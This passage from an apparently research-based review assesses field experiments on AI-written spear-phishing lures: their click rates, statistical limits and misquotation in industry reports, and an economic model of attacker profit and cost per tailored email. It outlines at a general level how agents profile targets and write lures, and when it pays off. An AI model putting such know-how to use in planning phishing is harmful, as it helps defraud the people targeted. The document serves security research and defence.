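Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its percentages, because the same people judge every version under the same conditions. Comparing a survey with a field trial is much riskier. Kim and colleagues compared their results with click rates from an earlier version of the university study, 26.6% for human-written lures and 16.7% for AI-written ones. They suggested that agents might match or beat human authors, though they acknowledged that the methods and participants differed. But their survey measured intentions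 rather than clicks, so the comparison gives little support to the suggestion. The later version of the university study puts the click rates at 10.9% and 12.2%, respectively.

A consistent trend in a survey may not hold in practice. Francia and colleagues found in a survey that ratings rose with each added level of detail, but when Czybik and colleagues sent tailored lures to real university staff, richer profiles gave worse results.

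## An experiment in which AI lures matched expert ones

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues ran another campus experiment, this time with an AI agent that looked up each person, wrote and sent them an email, and recorded whether they clicked. Its lures had a click rate of 54%, the same as lures written by human experts. The researchers published this result in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, in November 2024 and in a journal in February 2026. Microsoft and others have since quoted the 54% without mentioning the experts' result.

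### Design and click rates

The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a charity donation of the same amount. Participants gave their university and field when they signed up. The largest groups were in technology and computer science (28%) and in life sciences and healthcare (25%). The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails based on these details, but not that the emails would be phishing or that anyone would record their clicks, because they judged that a warning would make people suspicious. The university's ethics board approved the deception, and all participants received a full explanation afterwards.

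The researchers used a spreadsheet function to assign participants at random to four groups. The control group got an old spam email, edited by the researchers, that advertised a paid research workshop. For the second group, the researchers acted as the human experts and wrote an email inviting students from any discipline to apply for research assistant positions. They applied the V-Triad from their 2023 experiment and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity. For the third group, GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a lure from it. The fourth group's lures were made the same way, but two of the researchers checked each one and could correct it before it was sent. They changed 8% of the profiles and 48% of the texts, mostly by altering a word or two.

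The researchers call the third group's lures fully automated. The work on each target was automated, but people had chosen Claude after comparing drafts from several models and had written its instructions, which covered the same persuasion techniques as the expert email. The AI lures therefore drew on some of the experts' skill.

The table gives click rates as percentages of messages sent. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true click rates compatible with each result.

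| Lure | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

Each AI group produced 14 clicks, and the rates differ only because one group had an extra member. Automated link checkers, which confused the results of the early Twitter experiment, probably had little effect here. They would have opened the control group's links too, but only three of those were opened.

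### Why people trusted or distrusted the lures

Anyone who clicked saw a page describing the study, with questions about why they had clicked and whether anything had seemed suspicious. Everyone else got similar questions about a week later. The researchers sorted the answers into reasons for trust and for suspicion under five headings: the email's presentation, requested action, reasoning, personal content and sender.

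The AI and expert lures did equally well on presentation (spelling, grammar and layout). Some people trusted an email because it matched what they were already doing. One was looking for a job and had the right background, and another was applying for similar research programmes.

These explanations are weaker evidence than the clicks. The people who clicked knew that the email was part of a study when they explained themselves, and the others were remembering an email from a week earlier. The researchers also agreed on the categories together instead of sorting the answers independently. They acknowledge that other people might have sorted the answers differently and that their own analysis may have missed patterns their theories did not predict.

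### How much the tie can show

The experts' 54% and the AI's 54% come from 50 people in total. The standard formula for a 95% interval shows how much the true difference could vary. Here p is each group's click rate and n is its size:

> (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The AI lures succeeded 14 times out of 26 and the expert lures 13 times out of 24, a difference of −0.3 percentage points, plus or minus 28. If the experts' true rate was 54%, the AI's could have been anywhere from 26% to 81%. The data are therefore consistent with an AI that is anywhere from half to one and a half times as effective as the experts.

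The researchers combined the two AI groups in a later test because the human edits were so minor. Together, the groups had 28 clicks from 51 people, which narrows the margin only a little, to 24 points. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 190 people in each group.

The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large difference between groups. A sample big enough for that can still be far too small to show that two groups are equal. The sample was big enough to compare the AI lures with the control group, which they beat by 42 points, plus or minus 23. The much larger trial by Bethany and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4 and a professional writer to within about 1.3 points either way, but it did not use tailored lures.

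The small groups also weaken the claim that AI had caught up since the 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4 alone scored 30% and people using the V-Triad scored 69%. The rise from 30% to 54% has a margin of about 26 points, so it could just about be chance. The human lure's rate fell by 15 points over the same period, presumably not because the researchers had become less skilled. The offer had changed from a gift card to a research position, which could have affected both rates. The preprint nevertheless includes a straight-line projection that models would soon outperform experts. These two experiments are poor evidence for that, although models have improved a great deal since 2024 and current ones may well outperform experts.

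### One expert email for the whole group

The AI wrote a separate lure for each person, based on that person's profile, while the experts wrote one email for their entire group. The researchers classified the AI lures as hyper-personalized and the expert email as semi-personalized. The experiment therefore did not test whether an AI can tailor a lure as well as an expert can. That would have required the experts to research and write to each person individually.

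In Nora Feld's orchestra, the expert approach would be to send all the players the same convincing email about the spring concert. The AI approach would be to send each player a different email, and only Nora's would mention the viola parts. Both might work well, because all the players are interested in the concert.

The tie can also be read as a disappointing result for tailoring. The agent searched the web for every target, yet its lures did no better than an email that relied on little more than the recipients' link to a university. The margins of error are wide enough that tailoring could still have helped a good deal, but the click rates show no sign of it.

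Heiding and colleagues respond that the expert email worked because the recipients were so similar. Almost any student or researcher might want a research position, but the same email would probably fail at a company or with a more varied group. An expert would have to write a new version for each kind of recipient, while the agent could adapt to each person at little extra cost. They also expect personalized lures to work better on people with a detailed public record. This is plausible and would be a strong argument for the agent, but they did not test it. All their participants had some connection with a university.

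### The faulty link

The expert group's result has another problem. The link in the expert email was supposed to cover a few words, but in 11 of the 24 emails it also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 people whose email was correct (38%).

The researchers discuss the error in an appendix. Only one participant mentioned it, and others wrote that nothing about the email had looked suspicious. The researchers suggest that the larger link may have drawn attention, or that an obvious mistake made the sender seem human. People may also have tapped the large link by accident, especially on a phone. In the journal version, the researchers add that the difference may be noise, since it is not statistically significant.

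Their comparison understates the difference, however, because it sets the 72% they report for the faulty emails against 54% for the whole expert group, which includes those same emails. Comparing the faulty emails with the other expert emails gives 73% against 38%. A gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight, so the error may have made no difference.

If the error did attract clicks, the email the experts meant to send would have had a click rate below 54%. Compared with the 13 correct emails alone, the AI was ahead by 15 points, 54% to 38%, with a margin of error of 33 points. So the error may have hidden an advantage for the AI, but 13 people are too few to tell.

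### Volunteers who were expecting an email

The participants had agreed to receive emails based on their university and field, so a stranger's email about research in that field was close to what the researchers had told them to expect. Some may have thought that opening the link was part of the study. Nora has made no such agreement, and a stranger's email about her viola part might make her wonder how the sender knew about it.

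This probably raised the click rates for the expert and AI lures, and it may have helped the AI lures most because they most closely matched what people had disclosed. The cover story kept participants from looking for phishing, as intended, but it also gave them a reason to trust targeted emails. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, where the recipients were ordinary employees instead of volunteers, about 11% to 12% clicked. Those lures were generic, so the cover story is only one possible reason for the gap.

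Other features of the experiment may have lowered the rates. The lures came from an unfamiliar address, which a real attacker can sometimes avoid. Some participants may also never have seen their email, so the true rates could be higher, according to the preprint. After signing up, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked on a lure or claimed their gift card or donation within a week.

However, counting only active participants would exaggerate the rates, as it did in the 2023 experiment, because 44 of the 60 were people who clicked. Someone who read the lure, ignored it and didn't claim $5 counts as inactive. The journal version omits this figure.

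### A weak and altered control

The AI lures had a click rate 42 points higher than the control email, but this gap does not measure what AI or tailoring adds. The control asked for $320 to attend a workshop, whereas the expert email offered a position. The control was also less personal, though it did address researchers. Any of these differences could have affected the click rate.

The dates in the emails may have mattered too. The printed control email advertises an eight-week workshop starting on 1 February 2024, while the printed examples of the expert and AI lures have application deadlines in November 2024. If the researchers sent all the emails at about the same time, the control group received an invitation to a workshop that had ended months earlier.

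On the other hand, the researchers made the control less suspicious than ordinary spam. In trial runs, email services blocked some of their spam examples, so they softened the text until every service they tried accepted it. They explain that they wanted to measure how people react to phishing, not how well filters work. This is reasonable, but it means the 12% applies to spam that has reached the inbox. Real bulk phishing would do much worse per message sent, because filters stop most of it.

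The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of the control group to click, and took the 12% who did as a sign that even crude phishing remains moderately effective. But that 12% was three people, and one fewer click would have made it 8%.

### How the 54% figure spread

Within months, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike cited the preprint in its *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025), which compared a 54% click rate for messages generated by language models with 12% for "likely human-written" ones. The 12% is the control group's rate. The description is defensible because a person probably did write the original spam, but readers could easily mistake the figure for the study's human baseline. The report omits the lure written by human experts, which also had a 54% click rate.

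Accounts of the result soon dropped the qualification. CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks*, a web page promoting the report, describes the 12% as the rate for "human-crafted phishing attempts" and states that AI vastly outperformed them. In August 2025, the law firm Morgan Lewis repeated the comparison for its clients in *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025*, using the phrase "human-generated attempts".

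In its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025, Microsoft (2025) gave the same two click rates and called the difference a 4.5-fold increase. That sentence has no citation, but two sentences later the report cites the preprint by Heiding and colleagues for the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Both click rates match the preprint exactly, so it is almost certainly their source too.

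Microsoft described the 12% as the rate for "standard attempts", which is more accurate than the description on CrowdStrike's web page, but it didn't mention the experts' result or the size of the experiment. The figures appear in a section on how phishing had changed over the past year, in a report that draws heavily on Microsoft's own monitoring, so a reader could easily think Microsoft had measured them in real attacks. A summary sheet from Microsoft makes this mistake even easier, because it displays the 54%, which comes from 26 volunteers, beside a statistic from 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts.

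The games magazine PC Gamer quoted Microsoft's wording correctly in its article but changed "standard attempts" to "human ones" in the headline: *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*. In the experiment, people fell for the AI's lures and the human experts' lure at the same rate.

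## An experiment on 7,700 university staff

Czybik and colleagues compared AI-tailored phishing emails with ones that a phishing researcher researched and wrote for each person by hand, a comparison the 101-person experiment could not make. They sent the emails to about 7,700 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, in the largest field experiment so far in which a model wrote to each target individually. The researcher's emails had a click rate of 24%, compared with 10% for those tailored by small AI models and about 4% for generic ones.

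Czybik and colleagues presented the work in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference. Among people with public information, the AI-tailored lures had about 1.8 times the click rate of the generic ones. They write in their abstract that AI tailoring "almost triples the click rate", but most of the generic lures went to people with no public information, who clicked less often than others on the same emails.

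### Who received which lure

Only people with public information, about half of the staff, could receive tailored lures. They went into one of four groups at random:

| Lure | People with public information | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 0 |
| Tailored by a researcher | 100 | 0 |
| Generic, written by AI | 300 | 1,865 |
| Generic, written by a person | 300 | 1,866 |

The models that tailored the lures all ran on the researchers' own hardware, partly because of the university's privacy requirements. A version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) extracted the relevant text from web pages. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the profiles. Microsoft's Phi-4, which is the same size and was given extra training on examples from GPT-4o, invented a sender to suit each person and wrote the email. These are small models,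 and the researchers did not try to find the best ones.

The AI-tailored lures were mostly about university matters such as conferences, seminars and research collaborations. The researchers read all of them before sending and removed four with inappropriate content.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human lures and could choose from the same invented senders. For each target, the researcher spent five minutes gathering information from five websites and two minutes writing. The 100 lures took 11 hours and 40 minutes in total.

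One generic lure imitated a password reset for the university's file-sharing service and followed a template from the university's earlier awareness training. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a survey about communication at the university. The researchers picked it from three drafts.

The experiment was part of the university's mandatory phishing training. A week before the first lures went out, all staff received an email announcing the training, with advice on spotting phishing and an instruction to delete suspicious emails without clicking. It did not say when the lures would come. The university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, though in a separate test the filter caught almost none of the lures.

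| Lure | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate (messages delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for the AI-tailored lures, based on the 3,310 messages sent. Its other three headline rates are based on messages delivered, and on that basis the rate for the AI-tailored lures would be 10.4%.

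### Why the gain is closer to double than triple

People with public information were more likely to click even when the emails were identical. They clicked on 5.9% of the generic lures delivered to them, compared with 3.6% for people without public information. One reason may be that some addresses with no trace online belong to accounts that nobody reads. Only about 83% of the lures sent to people without public information arrived, compared with 96% of the AI-tailored ones.

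Comparing all the tailored lures with all the generic ones therefore mixes the effect of tailoring with a difference between the recipients. An appendix to the paper has the figures for a fairer comparison, limited to people with public information:

> AI-tailored lures: 330 / 3,177 = 10.4%
>
> generic lures: (18 + 14) / (264 + 283) = 32 / 547 = 5.9%
>
> ratio: 10.4 / 5.9 ≈ 1.8

Here 18 and 14 are the clicks on the AI-written and human-written generic lures, and 264 and 283 are the numbers delivered. The results depend on which generic lures go into the comparison:

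| Generic lures compared | Their click rate | Ratio for AI-tailored lures | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 3.9% | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| People with public information | 5.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| The same people, human-written lure only | 4.9% | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| The same people, AI-written lure only | 6.8% | 1.5 | 0.96 to 2.4 |

Czybik and colleagues report a ratio of 2.74, which matches the 10.8% click rate for all tailored lures, including the researcher's, divided by the 3.9% rate for all generic lures. At one point they describe it as the gain "for users with public information", which is wrong, because 85% of the generic lures delivered went to people without any. *AI Goes Phishing*, from their Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes AI-generated phishing as three times as effective as generic phishing in its headline summary, but gives a factor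 of 2.4 in the text. That factor matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the human-written generic lure, so it probably has the same problem.

The comparison with the AI-written generic lure comes closest to testing tailoring alone, because a model wrote both emails. The gap narrowly misses statistical significance. If tailoring made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 15, above the usual threshold of one in 20.

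However, the tailored lures reached 96% of their recipients and the generic lure only 88%, so the people they reached may not be fully comparable. Calculating click rates from all messages sent keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. The rates are then 10.0% and 6.0%, and the difference narrowly passes the significance threshold, so the result is best treated as borderline. Czybik and colleagues write that the effect is consistent whether a person or a model wrote the generic emails, but there were too few clicks among comparable recipients to establish this.

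Even the 1.8 figure does not isolate the effect of personal facts, because the tailored lures also had different topics and senders. Those differences had a large effect in the trial by Bethany and colleagues. Staff in Braunschweig had also seen similar password-reset lures in two training campaigns in 2024, when 5.3% and 7.0% clicked, so some may have recognized the trick. An attacker could guess that academics are interested in conferences without looking anybody up, so a fairer test would include a generic conference invitation.

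The researcher's lures are stronger evidence that tailoring works. Their click rate was 24.2% (95% interval 17% to 34%), about four times the 5.9% for generic lures sent to comparable people. The Indiana experiment of 2005 found a similar gain, 4.5-fold. AI tailoring raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points, only about a quarter of the researcher's 18.4-point gain, even though the models had similar information. The main limit on the automated attack in Braunschweig was apparently how well the models used the facts, since a person with five websites and seven minutes could do much more.

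One author wrote all 100 human lures, so another expert might have done better or worse. There is no good reason to treat the 24.2% as an upper limit on what more advanced models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. An expert with an hour for each target would probably do better than one with seven minutes, and a model can read far more than five websites.

### Why longer profiles led to fewer clicks

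Czybik and colleagues expected richer public information to make lures more convincing. They divided people into three groups by the length of the profile the model wrote about each person. They measured length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Short profiles had up to 476 tokens and long ones more than 656. The generic column below combines both generic lures.

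| Profile | AI-tailored lures | Generic lures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

People with long profiles clicked on tailored lures half as often as people with short profiles. Among those with long profiles, the click rate was 0.9 percentage points higher for tailored lures than for generic ones, plus or minus 3.6, so tailoring may not have helped at all.

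The researchers think the models handled long inputs badly. If a profile of Nora Feld includes only that she plays the viola in a certain orchestra, the email has to be about that. If it also includes her job, her degree and a talk she gave six years ago, the model may blend everything into a vague email. To test this, they compared the wording of the source text, the profile and the email.

The groups differed most in how closely the profiles followed their sources. The researchers compared how often each word appeared in a profile and in its source text using cosine similarity, which is 0 when texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. At the 60th percentile of each group, the similarity was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones.

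The emails themselves differed much less. The typical email reused 17% of the tokens in a long profile, compared with 18% for short and medium profiles. Emails based on long profiles probably reused more of the profile in total, since 17% of 656 tokens is about 112 and 18% of 476 is about 86. This suggests that people with long profiles got more personal emails, although Czybik and colleagues take the lower percentage as a sign that they got less personal ones.

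The researchers also compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with the 15 most frequent in the email, leaving out common words such as "the". They divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. A score of 0.1 or less means the lists shared at most two words. This was true of 70% of emails based on long profiles, 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The difference is in the direction the researchers expected, but it seems too small to explain why clicks halved. The medium group had the closest match and still clicked no more than the short group.

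Errors may be a better explanation than vagueness. Wrong details raised suspicion in the survey by Francia and colleagues, and a longer profile can contain more of them. But this is a guess, because the accuracy of the Braunschweig profiles is unknown.

The recipients may also have differed. People with long public records are probably more senior on average and may be warier of unexpected email. If they were warier of all phishing, they should have clicked less on the generic lures, but the generic click rate was 5.5% for both short and long profiles. Each rate is based on only ten clicks, however. If general wariness had halved the rate for long profiles, the expected number of clicks would have been about five instead of ten, and the data cannot rule out an effect of that size.

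A narrower kind of wariness would fit the data better. Well-known academics get many invitations to obscure conferences and offers of collaboration from strangers, and they may routinely delete such emails, which the tailored lures closely resembled. They would have had no special reason to ignore generic lures such as a password reset or a staff survey.

The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the researchers collected clicks anonymously and had no information about seniority. The researcher's emails could have helped, because if people with long profiles ignored those too, the cause would more likely be the recipients than the models. But the paper gives only the total for those 100 people, and a third of them would be too few for a reliable answer.

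A company trial also found that more personal detail was not always better. The thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tailored emails to either the organization or the individual. According to Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email*, the firm was KPMG and the emails drew on employee data such as job title, department and office location. Both kinds of email got more clicks than generic emails had in the past, but more recipients completed the requested action when the email was tailored to the organization than to the individual. Errors in the personal details are a less likely explanation here, because an employer's own records are less likely to contain them than a web search. The thesis suggests that very personal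 emails can arouse mistrust.

### Why AI tied with experts in one experiment and lost in the other

People at universities received AI-tailored lures in both the 101-person experiment by Heiding and colleagues and the Braunschweig experiment, but the results were very different. The click rates below are based on messages sent for the 101-person experiment and messages delivered for Braunschweig.

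| | 101-person experiment | Braunschweig |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Local models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Human baseline | One email for the whole group | A separate email for each person |
| Recipients | Volunteers, mainly students and researchers | Staff in all kinds of jobs |
| What they were told to expect | Targeted marketing emails | Phishing training |
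| AI-tailored lures | 54% | 10.4% |
| Human lures | 54% | 24.2% |
| Generic lures | 12% | 5.9% |

Click rates were lower in Braunschweig for every kind of lure, including the generic ones. The recipients and the warning probably explain much of the difference. The volunteers had signed up for emails based on their field, whereas the staff in Braunschweig had just been reminded to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2019), in which people clicked more without a warning, and therefore regard their own rates as a lower limit.

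Results can vary widely even among volunteers. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that AI-generated phishing compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. Spam filters cannot explain why rates were lower in Braunschweig than in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, because only the Braunschweig lures were exempt from filtering.

AI tied with humans in one experiment and lost in the other. The human baselines and the models are more likely reasons for this than the warning and the recipients, which affected AI and human lures alike. If the experts in the 101-person experiment had written to each person individually, they might have beaten the AI. The AI in Braunschweig was much weaker, and a better model might have matched the researcher. Since the experiments differed in both respects, they cannot show how much each difference mattered.

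A little evidence suggests that a stronger model may help more with researching targets than with writing the emails, though nobody has tested this directly. Czybik and colleagues reviewed their emails and judged that the main weakness was the quality of the profiles. In their small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. At KPMG, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about equally well, but they did not have to search the web, decide which pages concerned the right person or condense them into a profile.

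The two experiments conflict less when each lure is compared with the generic lures in the same experiment. In the 101-person experiment, the human and AI lures each had about 4.7 times the click rate of the generic lures. In Braunschweig, the ratios were 4.1 for the human lures and 1.8 for the AI lures. But the generic lures in the smaller experiment got only three clicks, so the 95% interval for its AI ratio runs from 1.5 to 14, which includes the Braunschweig ratio of 1.8.

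The Braunschweig experiment is the better evidence on the effect of tailoring, because it had far more recipients and its generic lures came from the same period as the tailored ones. But it used a 14-billion-parameter model, which was already weak by the standards of 2025, so it is poor evidence of what current models can do. A criminal with access to a leading commercial model should do better than 10% against the same staff, though how much better is unknown.

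### Newer trials

*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026) tested a more capable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a small trial on students in Milan. As in Braunschweig, the system started with only an email address. It worked out likely names, looked for social media accounts, chose a topic from them and wrote the lure. Eight of the 28 students who received tailored lures clicked (29%), compared with one of the 27 who received a generic lure (4%).

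A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40, but the two groups were not comparable. Students in the tailored group had signed up through a form sent to courses on cybersecurity and machine learning. The university's IT department supplied the addresses for the generic group, which received its emails about three weeks later. The volunteers had agreed to let the project process their personal data, so they may have been more willing to open its emails, or more alert to a trick.

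Maroni also tested parts of the system separately on 152 people with personal websites or blogs. When the system had to choose among several possible names, it picked the right one only 51% of the time. In 86% of cases, the topic suited the social media accounts the system had found. It suited the person's real accounts in only 51%, because the system had often found somebody else's, so a convincing email can be about the wrong person. Three students replied to their tailored lures. One pointed out a wrong name, another pointed out a wrong interest, and the third recognized the email as phishing.

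No published field trial seems to have used a leading model from 2026, and no replication of the Braunschweig experiment has appeared. In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported an older finding that AI-generated messages had fooled people more often than human-written ones. It comes from the small text-message pilot with GPT-4, in which people only said what they would click on. The pilot's preprint, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), had been public for more than two years.

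Ethical rules are one reason field trials lag behind the models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate AI-generated lures alongside real phishing emails instead of sending tailored lures to their targets, which would raise "substantial ethical concerns". In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues got around the need for consent by joining a training programme that staff could not leave. The staff council required them to collect clicks anonymously so that the employer could not punish anyone for clicking. Anonymity also meant that nobody could withdraw afterwards, because the researchers could not tell whose data to delete. The researchers call the arrangement a compromise for their own setting and advise against using it as a general template.

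## What the economics predicts and what attackers are seen to do

Most of the field experiments end when the target clicks, so they don't measure how much money an attacker would make. Heiding and colleagues added an economic model to their 101-person experiment to estimate this for AI phishing. Following a standard approach in the economics of crime, the model assumes that people take up phishing if it pays better than the other work available to them.

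### Profit per hour

The model compares the revenue and cost of a single message:

> expected revenue = m × p × q
>
> cost = w × t + C
>
> profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w

Here m is the payoff from a successful attack, p the click rate and q the conversion rate. The attacker spends t hours on each message and could earn w per hour elsewhere, and C is the fixed cost of a message. (The paper prints the cost as wt − C, but its results add C.)

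Heiding and colleagues set the payoff at $136 and the conversion rate at 2.35%. They used an hourly wage of either $34.55, the United States average in January 2024, or $2.25, their estimate of the global average. The fixed cost is one cent to send a message, plus four cents for the models if an AI researches and writes it.

The AI lures had a click rate of 53.8%, so each message brings in an expected $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72. Subtracting the five cents leaves $1.67. At one minute per message, that is about $100 an hour, or $66 after subtracting the US wage.

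The expert lures had almost the same click rate, and each brings in $1.72 after costs. But each one takes 30 minutes in the model, so the expert makes $3.44 an hour, which is $31 an hour less than an ordinary US job pays.

| Lure | Minutes per message | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited spam (control) | 15 | −$33.1 | −$0.8 |
| Human experts | 30 | −$31.1 | $1.2 |
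| AI | 1 | $65.7 | $98.0 |
| AI with human edits | 4.4 | $7.4 | $39.7 |

The last row does not follow from the formula. At 4.4 minutes per message, AI with human edits would lose about $11 an hour at the US wage. The researchers may have calculated an hourly profit for each email and then averaged the results, which would give too much weight to emails that needed little editing.

### The gain comes from saved time

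In the model, the AI's whole advantage is the time it saves. An expert who needed only one minute per message would make $69 an hour at the US wage, slightly more than the AI. If the AI lures took 30 minutes each, the attacker would lose $31 an hour, the same as with the expert's lures.

That makes the time estimates crucial, and they are weak. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and at the US wage the profit disappears if each message takes just under three minutes. But an attacker who lets the system run without checking its work might spend almost no time per message. Profit per hour then stops being a useful measure, and other things limit the attacker, such as the number of suitable targets.

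The 30 minutes per recipient that the model counts for the expert are a bigger problem. The researchers needed roughly that long to research and write to one person by hand, but the expert email in their experiment was a single text sent to all 24 people in the group. The model therefore combines the click rate of a shared email with the cost of an individual one. Half an hour spread over 24 people is 75 seconds each, and at that speed the expert would make about $48 an hour at the US wage. The model also counts 15 minutes for each recipient of the control email, although they all received identical text.

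Thirty minutes would be a fair estimate for an expert who wrote to each person individually. But the 54% click rate might not apply in that case, because nobody in the experiment received such a lure.

A researcher in Braunschweig spent seven minutes on each lure and achieved a 24.2% click rate. With the other inputs unchanged, an attacker who matched those figures would lose $28 an hour at the US wage and make about $4 an hour at the global wage.

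### What happens at a 10% click rate

The AI-tailored lures in Braunschweig had a click rate of about 10%. Each would bring in 32 cents, or 27 cents after costs, which comes to $16 an hour before wages. Subtracting wages leaves a loss of $18 an hour at the US wage and a profit of $14 an hour at the global wage. At the global wage, the AI lures would earn about three times as much per hour as the researcher's, although people clicked on them less than half as often.

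The conversion rate matters as much as the click rate. Heiding and colleagues also tried a low conversion rate of 0.6% and a high one of 7.9%. The table shows the hourly profit for AI lures at one minute per message.

| Click rate | Conversion rate | US wage | Global wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.6% | −$11 | $21 |
| 54% | 2.35% | $66 | $98 |
| 54% | 7.9% | $310 | $342 |
| 10% | 0.6% | −$33 | −$0.4 |
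| 10% | 2.35% | −$18 | $14 |
| 10% | 7.9% | $27 | $59 |

At the middle conversion rate, an attacker who could earn the US wage elsewhere needs a click rate of about 20% to break even, while one who could earn the global average needs less than 3%. If the model is roughly right, automated spear-phishing will mostly attract people who couldn't earn much elsewhere, or people whose attacks need almost no supervision.

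According to the paper's abstract, profitability increases by up to 50 times, a figure Microsoft has repeated. This ratio is very unstable because the expert's profit is close to zero. The paper's results give ratios of about 36 and 82 in the two cases where both the expert and the AI make a profit.

### The cost of a tailored lure

The cost per message is the best-supported part of the model, since two very different systems cost about the same. Heiding and colleagues paid OpenAI and Anthropic about four cents per email for research and writing. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware and estimated that an attacker renting it would pay about $120 for 4,010 emails, or just under three cents each. That total includes $20 for web searches, and the rest is for about 50 hours of computing. (Their introduction gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, which would be 4.5 cents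 each.) Each email took about 45 seconds of computing, compared with seven minutes of work for the researcher.

A criminal who already sends phishing in bulk profits from tailoring if the extra clicks are worth more than the extra few cents it costs. Among people in Braunschweig with public information, tailoring raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points, so each extra click cost about 67 cents. In the model by Heiding and colleagues, a click is worth $3.20 on average. Tailoring would be worthwhile even at a quarter of that value.

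But the model may greatly overstate revenue per message. It implies that even the crude control email earns 37 cents per recipient, about 46,000 times the $0.000008 per email earned by the spam campaign in Herley's arithmetic. Delivery explains some of that gap, since most of the spam would never have reached an inbox and the control email did. Still, an attacker whose revenue per message was close to the spam campaign's could not afford to spend three cents on each one.

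Building the system also takes labor. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, worth $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. With their click rate and the global wage, an attacker would have to target 9,878 people to recover this cost at the middle conversion rate, 2,832 at the high rate and 45,860 at the low rate. At a 10% click rate, the middle figure rises to about 69,000 people, many times the number of people with public information at the university in Braunschweig.

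The researchers also write that AI is more profitable than human experts for a group of about 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. Their figures contradict this. At the middle rate, a group of 5,000 is too small to recover the AI's development costs, while the expert would make about $3,000 after 2,500 hours of work. The AI becomes more profitable than the expert only when the group reaches nearly 16,000 people.

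Development costs matter less if attackers can share them. Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* describes a market in which criminals rent ready-made phishing platforms and need little skill. The developer of such a platform could spread the $16,120 over many customers. Coding agents have also improved a lot since 2024, so the work would probably take fewer than 260 hours now.

### What happens after the click

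Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing. The 2.35% is the median across industries, the 0.6% comes from real estate and the 7.9% from food and drink. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be different. People who have already believed a lure may be easier to deceive again, or they may notice the trick when a page asks for their password.

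Employers' phishing simulations provide some evidence on the second possibility, because many record whether people enter a password after clicking. The security company Fortra collected results for 14 million recipients. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Pavlica (2025) ran a simulation with 430 participants for a thesis. The security company Rapid7 (2019) tested chief executives with a lure about their hotel rooms for an upcoming event, the only tailored lure in this group. Bethany and colleagues also recorded how many people entered data in their trial at a large university.

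| Simulation | Clicked | Entered a password or other data | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 12.5% | 3.0% | 24% |
| Fortra | 5.4% | 2.0% | 37% |
| Bethany and colleagues, human lures | 10.9% | 4.8% | 44% |
| Bethany and colleagues, GPT-4 lures | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Pavlica | 46% | 25% | 54% |
| Rapid7 | 57% | 35% | 61% |

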